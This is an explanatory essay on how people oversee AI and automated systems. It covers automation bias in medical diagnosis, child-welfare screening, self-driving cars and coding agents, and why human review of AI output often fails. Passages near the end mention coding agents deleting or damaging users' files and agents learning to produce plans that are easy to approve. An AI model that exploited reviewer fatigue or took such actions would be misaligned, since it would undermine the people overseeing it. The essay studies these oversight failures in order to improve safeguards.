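Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms a BI-RADS category (the standard scale for breast images). Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

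| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested the wrong category, they did better than the other groups but still gave a wrong category more than half the time. Copying every suggestion would have given the right category for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70 percent. If the figures in the table apply to those 40, the three groups scored about 62, 64 and 71 percent overall, so only the very experienced group did as well as they would have by copying the AI.

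These results don't show how much of the drop the advice caused. As Diagnostic Imaging reported, Dratsch and colleagues did not compare the radiologists' performance with and without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

A more recent experiment includes the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases. Readers typically caught 71 percent of these cancers alone and 39 percent with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked around these images slightly less with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

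The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases where it marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the tool and 21 percent without it. They apparently examined the marks and dismissed many of them, whereas they had no mark to examine when the tool missed a tumour. A scanner that makes the software miss tumours may therefore do more harm than one that makes it raise false alarms. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just ten readers and they always read the cases without the tool first.

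Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent. Each group had only 30 readings, so the study can't rule out a smaller effect on experts.

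Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of them. People had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy. Of the radiologists, 28 percent misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and another 28 percent diagnosed both correctly. Of the other physicians, 42 percent misdiagnosed both and 17 percent diagnosed both correctly.

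AI advice can also remove an advantage people have over the AI. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about ten intensive-care patients. They did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily alone, so the first of the five conditions held and the two should have worked well together. But when nurses saw misleading predictions for these cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

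### Rejecting good advice

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named the opposite tendency "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some wrong ones, became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

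De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task affects whether automation bias or algorithm aversion is more common. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the correct answer. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasting, such as predicting how well a student will do, where even the best method is often wrong. People may take these unavoidable errors as a sign that the algorithm is bad.

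Underreliance on AI also occurs in diagnosis. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz on radiologists with AI assistance. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also didn't allow for the overlap between the two, which makes agreement weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. The economists concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

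People's opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they will use it. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from an AI system, but they followed it just as often. A hospital that finds its staff sceptical of AI can't conclude that they will catch the software's errors.

General distrust of the software also helps less than knowing which cases to doubt. A radiologist who sees it misread several scans from the new machine may start ignoring it on scans from the old one, where it is still more accurate than she is.

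### When the AI gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice that an AI system is failing. They asked 48 people, 18 of them medical students in their final year, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI advice. Participants read that the system was 96 percent accurate, but the researchers had set its accuracy at 90 percent in the first block of ten recordings, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third, and zero in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

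Participants' accuracy with the advice fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of the participants also answered before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder.

The same participants made both kinds of error. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some good advice. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants, because they accepted some bad advice. In the last block, a participant who realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by giving the opposite answer each time.

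Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said it had. Participants also became less confident in the answers they gave before seeing the advice, although those answers stayed just as accurate. This confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system when they disagreed with it.

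A fault might be easier or harder to notice in practice than in this experiment. A hospital physician can examine the patient, but she may be tired and rushed, and the AI's performance may decline more slowly. The blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of falling reliability from that of time. They also can't tell how much the mismatched pictures contributed to the result in the last block.

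Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin studied covariate shift in a 2021 experiment with laypeople. Participants relied on a model more for cases unlike its training data than for familiar ones, when they should have relied on it less. One possible reason is that people also find unfamiliar cases harder, so they most want help with the cases where the model performs worst. Making participants aware that the model might perform differently on different data reduced their overreliance.

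Even people who know that an AI needs correcting may correct it by the wrong amount. Suppose an AI predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its predictions are one day too low for ordinary patients and nine days too low for very unusual ones. Someone who adds five days to every prediction will make them four days too high for the ordinary patients and leave them four days too low for the unusual ones.

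In an online experiment reported in *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked participants to adjust an AI's predictions. Some participants saw a mix of ordinary and unusual cases, while others saw only one kind. Those who saw the mix made adjustments that were too similar across the two kinds, and their answers were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. The mixed condition is more like real work, in which a few unfamiliar cases arrive among many ordinary ones.

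### The child-welfare screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how experienced staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded to a faulty AI system. The hotline's call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software scored most reports from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would later be taken from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal was in the top range, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

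Because of a technical fault, some counts and indicators reached the model as zero when they should have been higher. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores the workers had seen with recalculated ones. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction, leaving out cases where the law required an investigation.

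Workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, they were just as likely to investigate the highest-risk reports.

They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where closing a report needed a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 percent of all reports in this group and 57 percent of those the fault had put there by mistake, so most of the families wrongly placed in the group still received a visit.

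A worker who ignored the software would also have investigated more of the reports with wrongly low scores, because those families' records did look worse. But the workers evidently didn't ignore it. Before the software arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the reports it would have placed in the highest-risk group, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The approval rule probably explains part of this rise.

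The visits provide some evidence that the workers were right. Among the visited families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, and for 15 percent of the others.

### What the screeners had that laboratory participants lacked

The most important difference is probably that the call workers had information the model didn't. They heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct values. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who disagreed with the AI could consult little more than the recording, pictures of the sound, and a few details such as the patient's age group and sex.

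The call workers' cases were also unfamiliar only to the model, because the fault changed its inputs but the workers dealt with similar families and problems every day. By contrast, images from a new scanner are unfamiliar to both the model and the radiologist. The field study therefore shows that people can make up for corrupted data, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can cope with situations that are new to everyone.

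If a software error sets every patient's age to zero, a hospital radiologist can see the real age in the file and discount a strange score. But she has only the same misleading image as the software when a new scanner makes harmless tissue look dense.

Experience and authority may have helped as well. The call workers had learned to judge reports before the software existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is an open question whether new staff would do as well. The workers could override the score, although overriding the highest scores required a supervisor's approval. They were also deciding about real children, so they had more at stake than laboratory participants do.

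The researchers couldn't vary any of these factors, so the study doesn't show which one mattered most. Experience alone is not enough, since the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment followed many of the wrong suggestions even though they were free to reject them.

The call workers corrected individual scores without needing to know that the software was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had shown its inputs, but they might equally have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

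### Testing the remedies

One popular remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer, but the evidence for it is mixed. It did not help overall in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites other experiments in which judging first improved decisions.

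When people judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, their answers also record what they thought without its influence. A hospital could track how often these answers differ from the AI's. Suppose physicians are right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with the AI in 26 percent of cases if it is 90 percent accurate, and in 44 percent if its accuracy falls to 60 percent. A manager could see this rise within weeks, without knowing who was right in any single case, even if none of the physicians had noticed a change. The method would fail if the new images misled the physicians and the AI in the same way.

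Warnings improved answers more than judging first did. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues alerted participants that a case lay outside the range of the AI's training data, their answers came 35 percent closer to the best possible prediction. Telling them when a case was ordinary brought the answers 28 percent closer, and doing both, 49 percent. If the 49 percent improvement applied to the people in the first experiment, their answers would still be 24 to 41 percent further off than those of people who saw only one kind of case.

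The warnings in *Warnings and Endorsements* depended on knowing which cases were unusual. Identifying them is easy when a single number, such as a patient's age, is outside the range in the archive. It is much harder with images, as the results from detectors of unfamiliar cases showed. A detector that misses an unfamiliar scan does extra harm if the software then presents the scan as ordinary, because people respond to that reassurance too.

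In the research that Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, and they sometimes increased trust in wrong ones. Showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Morey and colleagues found that highlighting the data relevant to a patient's condition did not significantly change the effect of a misleading prediction.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found the opposite, though with only four radiologists. The effect of an explanation may depend largely on whether it gives people something they can check. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people trusted an assistant more appropriately when it showed them evidence without its verdict.

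Green cites research that found training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. This may be because physicians can know that AI systems make mistakes but lack the information to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

Teaching staff to notice changes in their surroundings may be more useful. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* recommends that frontline staff have a way to report a possible shift, such as the arrival of a new imaging device, so that a committee can review it. Staff don't have to spot an error in an individual scan, because the technician who unpacks the new scanner can report it before the software has read any of its images.

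### When an update changes which answers to trust

People who use an AI system for long enough, and see how its cases turn out, can learn where it tends to fail. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out that an update can make this knowledge wrong even if it makes the AI more accurate. In their example, a doctor uses software that predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether a patient will soon be back in hospital, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

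A hypothetical example shows how the update can do harm. Suppose the old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all on younger patients. The doctor double-checks the AI's advice on those patients and corrects 35 of the errors, which leaves 15. The new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients. She doesn't check its advice on them, so all 20 remain. The team's errors therefore rise by a third, even though the AI makes fewer than half as many as before.

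Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which players decided whether to accept an AI's verdict that an object was defective. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead buy a perfect answer, for no net gain or loss. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every verdict earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to work out when the AI failed, for example on every object that was both blue and square.

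Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some players, the new version failed only on objects the old one had also got wrong, such as small blue squares, and these players earned more. For others, the new version made mistakes on objects the old one had got right. These players earned less than those whose AI was not updated, because they had to learn their AI's weaknesses again.

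The researchers define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. To measure compatibility on real data, they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. When both models used a standard statistical method to predict deaths in hospital, the second was better overall (an AUROC of 0.77 instead of 0.68), but its compatibility with the first was only 40 percent.

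Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = L + λD

L is the new model's ordinary loss. D is its loss on the cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much those cases count. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often make an update considerably more compatible before it lost much accuracy.

An update can do harm even with a high compatibility score. In the invented hospital example, the new version is still right on 930 of the 950 cases the old one got right, a score of 98 percent. The update does harm because the 20 new errors are all in the group the doctor has learned not to check.

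If a hospital retrains its software to cope with the new scanner, the staff may therefore need to relearn where it fails. They should see examples of the new version's mistakes before they use it, including mistakes on scans from the old machine.

### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made entirely by a machine, but an agency can comply by having an official approve every output without reading it. Others call for officials to use their own discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, which usually means that officials can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it.

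Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and in several places this has led to more people in jail. He also points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to judge the predictions, which can be harder than making them.

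Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes bad algorithms seem acceptable and shifts the blame for their failures. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system should be held responsible for the result.

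He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The best reply to Green's first objection is the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which he mentions in half a sentence. It found that trained officials corrected real errors in the kind of agency he writes about. Also, most of the evidence that people override algorithms badly comes from algorithms that were working as intended. Overruling an algorithm can start to help once the algorithm gets worse, as with Meehl's formulas. Even in the heart-sound experiment, participants did better than the AI once its accuracy fell to 60 percent or below.

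But those participants would have done even better without the AI, so involving them limited the damage but didn't prevent it. The call workers could consult other records, and an agency can check in advance whether its own staff can too. This supports Green's demand for evidence more than it supports a general rule that a person must approve every decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires system makers to help overseers stay alert to automation bias, but it doesn't ensure that overseers have an independent way to tell when the advice is wrong.

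Evidence about accuracy can't answer Green's second objection. If the call workers had missed every wrong score, the county would still have been responsible for the fault. The county disclosed the fault, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as unusual. Without that disclosure, nobody could have studied how well the workers coped.

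## Supervising systems that act by themselves

A radiologist who gets wrong advice from an AI system can look at the scan again, because nothing happens until she decides. Many other systems act without waiting for a person to decide. A self-driving car keeps moving, and a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) may delete a folder while its user is still reading the previous message. Like the radiologist, the supervisor of such a system has to judge the situation better than the system does, but she also has to step in before the harm is done.

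### Notice, understand, decide, act

A supervisor has to notice that something needs her attention, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and do it. Her intervention helps only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a car is driving itself at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, and fails to recognise a stalled lorry that comes into view 120 metres ahead. Braking hard from that speed takes about 30 metres, so the car's supervisor has roughly 4.5 seconds before she must brake. That is enough if she is watching the road. If she is reading a message and looks up after three seconds, she has 1.5 seconds left to work out what the lorry is doing and whether the car is already responding to it.

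The time a person has to intervene varies widely between systems. The nurse has hours to stop recall letters before they go out in the evening. Nobody can stop a command that erases a folder in a fraction of a second, so designers of coding agents often make the agent ask for approval first. This puts the person back in the loop and removes the time limit, but they may then have to make hundreds of decisions a day.

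### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, set out the main difficulty in a 1983 paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process partly because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator's job becomes watching a process that nearly always runs well and taking over when it doesn't.

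Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at running the plant by hand. Operators also have to take over when something abnormal is happening, which calls for more skill than usual, and they need to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants manually used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

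Bainbridge also cited research from 1950 by Norman Mackworth, who found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly judge in real time whether those decisions are right.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training. The supervisors of her day had learned their skills by running plants manually, and she warned that later generations would not have those skills. In her view, automation takes away the practice that people need for rare events. Her paper did not report an experiment, but driving researchers have since measured part of the problem.

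### How long drivers take to resume control

In many experiments, a simulated car drives itself and then tells the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone, when they were looking away from the road, when the warning made no sound or vibration, and when they had not already taken over during the experiment.

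Drivers also took longer to resume control when the situation was less urgent. This is partly because drivers with plenty of time have no reason to hurry, so a long takeover time is not always bad. In a 2017 experiment without an emergency, Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A designer who allows only for the average takeover time would give many drivers too little time.

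Drivers can also have both hands on the wheel without being in control. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer stably. Bainbridge's account would lead us to expect this delay, because the drivers still had to build up a picture of the traffic around them.

In most of these experiments, the car alerts the driver when she needs to take over, so she doesn't have to notice the problem herself. This makes the task easier than real supervision, where a system that misinterprets an unfamiliar situation may give a warning too late or not at all.

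### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
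| 5.6 to 1.2 | It keeps reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and loses the history of her movement each time |
| 1.2 | It determines that a collision is imminent, but a built-in delay of one second holds back emergency action |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

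Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the situation was unfamiliar to it, though ordinary to a person. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. People therefore had the advantage that the first of the five conditions requires, but this operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

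Uber's design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. Uber had added the one-second delay because the system was prone to false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while the computer was driving. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was less than the fastest average takeover time in the experiments.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had originally put two people in each car but had cut this to one. Its managers could review recordings of the operators but rarely did.

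Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over. The term only partly fits the Tempe crash, because the operator could have prevented it by watching the road. But Uber had given the operator, working alone at night, a monitoring task that Mackworth's research suggests nobody can do well for long.

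### When the car asks for help

Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driving seat, uses people to answer its software's questions rather than to watch the road constantly. When the software can't determine something with confidence, such as whether a row of cones closes a lane, it can send a question to a remote worker who sees the car's surroundings on a screen. The software uses the answer as additional information and continues to drive the car. This is a form of referral, so it works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty.

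It also needs enough people to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

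An example with invented figures shows how quickly this happens. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, 12 requests arrive each minute, and cars seldom wait long. Then a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute for 15 minutes.

| | Ten workers | Twenty workers | Ten workers, half as many requests during the power cut |
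|---|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving per minute | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Requests answered per minute | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Backlog after 15 minutes | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Wait for the last car in the queue | 30 min | 7.5 min | 7.5 min |
| Time to clear the backlog afterwards | 75 min | 11 min | 19 min |

With ten workers, a disruption of 15 minutes causes delays for an hour and a half. In practice the delays would be worse, because stranded cars block others, which may then need help too.

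The company can plan its staffing from average demand only if requests are independent of one another. Cones in one street are unrelated to a double-parked van in another, so on most days the busy and quiet moments roughly cancel out. A power cut, however, causes the same problem for every car in the district at once. Unfamiliar events often have a common cause like this. A new scanner in a hospital, for example, would affect every scan from its first day.

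Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help. Making dark traffic lights a familiar case for the software is sensible, but the engineers may not have prepared it for the next unusual event that affects a whole city.

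### When the work keeps growing

A reviewer's workload may keep rising, whereas the power cut eventually ended. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items for review, L is the time each needs for a proper review, and C is the reviewers' total time. When V × L exceeds C, either some items go unreviewed or each is reviewed more hastily. There is evidence of hastier review in patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

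If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the number of reviewers by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds what the reviewers can handle. At 30 percent growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones that point by only ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate helps more, because it roughly doubles the time that remains. Naito stresses that the model is a hypothesis and isn't based on measured values. It is meant for fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications and peer review, and not for hospitals, which control how many patients they scan.

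Software development seems to be moving in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Fewer comments don't prove that review got worse, since better code needs fewer. But some AI researchers have said publicly that they hardly read the code any more.

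### What developers approve

A developer supervising a coding agent needs to check both the code it writes and the actions it takes along the way, such as installing a package or opening a file of passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an action may never appear in the finished code, so a developer who reviews only the code can miss them. Many agents therefore show a prompt before a risky action and wait for the user to allow it.

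According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful user would do the same if 97 percent of the commands were harmless. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

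Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has built a classifier to replace the prompts, and it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

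The testers refused only six commands that the classifier let through. Requiring permission from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. This gain of 0.6 percentage points would have taken one human decision per prompt.

Anthropic published these results to promote the classifier, which is one reason to be cautious about them. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, missing six out of seven clearly dangerous commands is a poor result for a safeguard.

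Human supervision can fail because the supervisor lacks attention or information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file, so even an attentive supervisor may not know what they are approving.

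Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing an agent's records because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people can save their attention for those that can't.

People who stop approving each of an agent's actions can still supervise it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier usage data from Anthropic. New users let the agent run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from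 approving every step to watching and intervening, which is a move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Whether this is safer depends on whether they interrupt at the right moments, which these figures don't show.

An agent that asks more often isn't necessarily safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can lead to a worse outcome because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. This argument is based on a model rather than tests on people, but the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it.

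### Reviewing finished code

A developer can also let the agent finish and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, its code failed an automatic check, with a comment pointing to the error. For the remaining task, its code passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

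Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 percent). The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Hidden-defect tasks in which the participant… | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did any checking beyond the automatic check | 33 | 32 |
| checked something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
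| produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Almost all participants checked something, but when they missed a defect, it was usually because they had checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal this defect, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work would not. In five tasks over the two rounds, participants saw output that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

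Participants were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking developers whether they are sure would therefore reveal little about whether they had missed a defect. Time was more informative, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The share of hidden defects fixed also rose with skill, from 16.7 percent for beginners to 39.1 percent for intermediate programmers and 57.1 percent for advanced ones, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

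Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and one said this made him suspect a trap. This feedback may explain much of the improvement, though practice could also have helped. Few developers get such prompt feedback at work. Seeing a failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. When the hidden defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24, but when a correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people.

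The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and some defects were far harder to find than others (participants fixed 8 percent in one task and 75 percent in another), so we can infer little about real projects from the overall rate. But one task in three had a hidden defect, which should have made participants more watchful than developers whose agent is nearly always right.

Another drawback of checking only at the end is that an error may happen long before it shows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Typically, the first fault came 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. Restoring the agent's earlier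 state would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In many of the others, the fault was in the plan, so a restored agent would have repeated it. This suggests that a person's attention does more good at the planning stage, which is also where Anthropic's users say no most often.

### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that companies build agents in ways that make supervision harder than it has to be.

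The user of an agent must supervise it while doing her own job, and stopping to check slows her down. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records faster than she can read them. For each approval, she has to recall what the agent has done so far and predict what the action will lead to, and the approval prompt gives her little help with either. She approves more and more out of habit. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice and gradually becomes less able to judge the agent's work. The paper summarises this as "oversight degrades the overseer." If developers then train the next agent on her approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

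The paper proposes remedies in six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Choosing what to ask | The agent completes a unit of work and presents related changes together |
| Monitoring the supervision | The employer plants known errors to see whether the user catches them |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
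| Workload | Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work |

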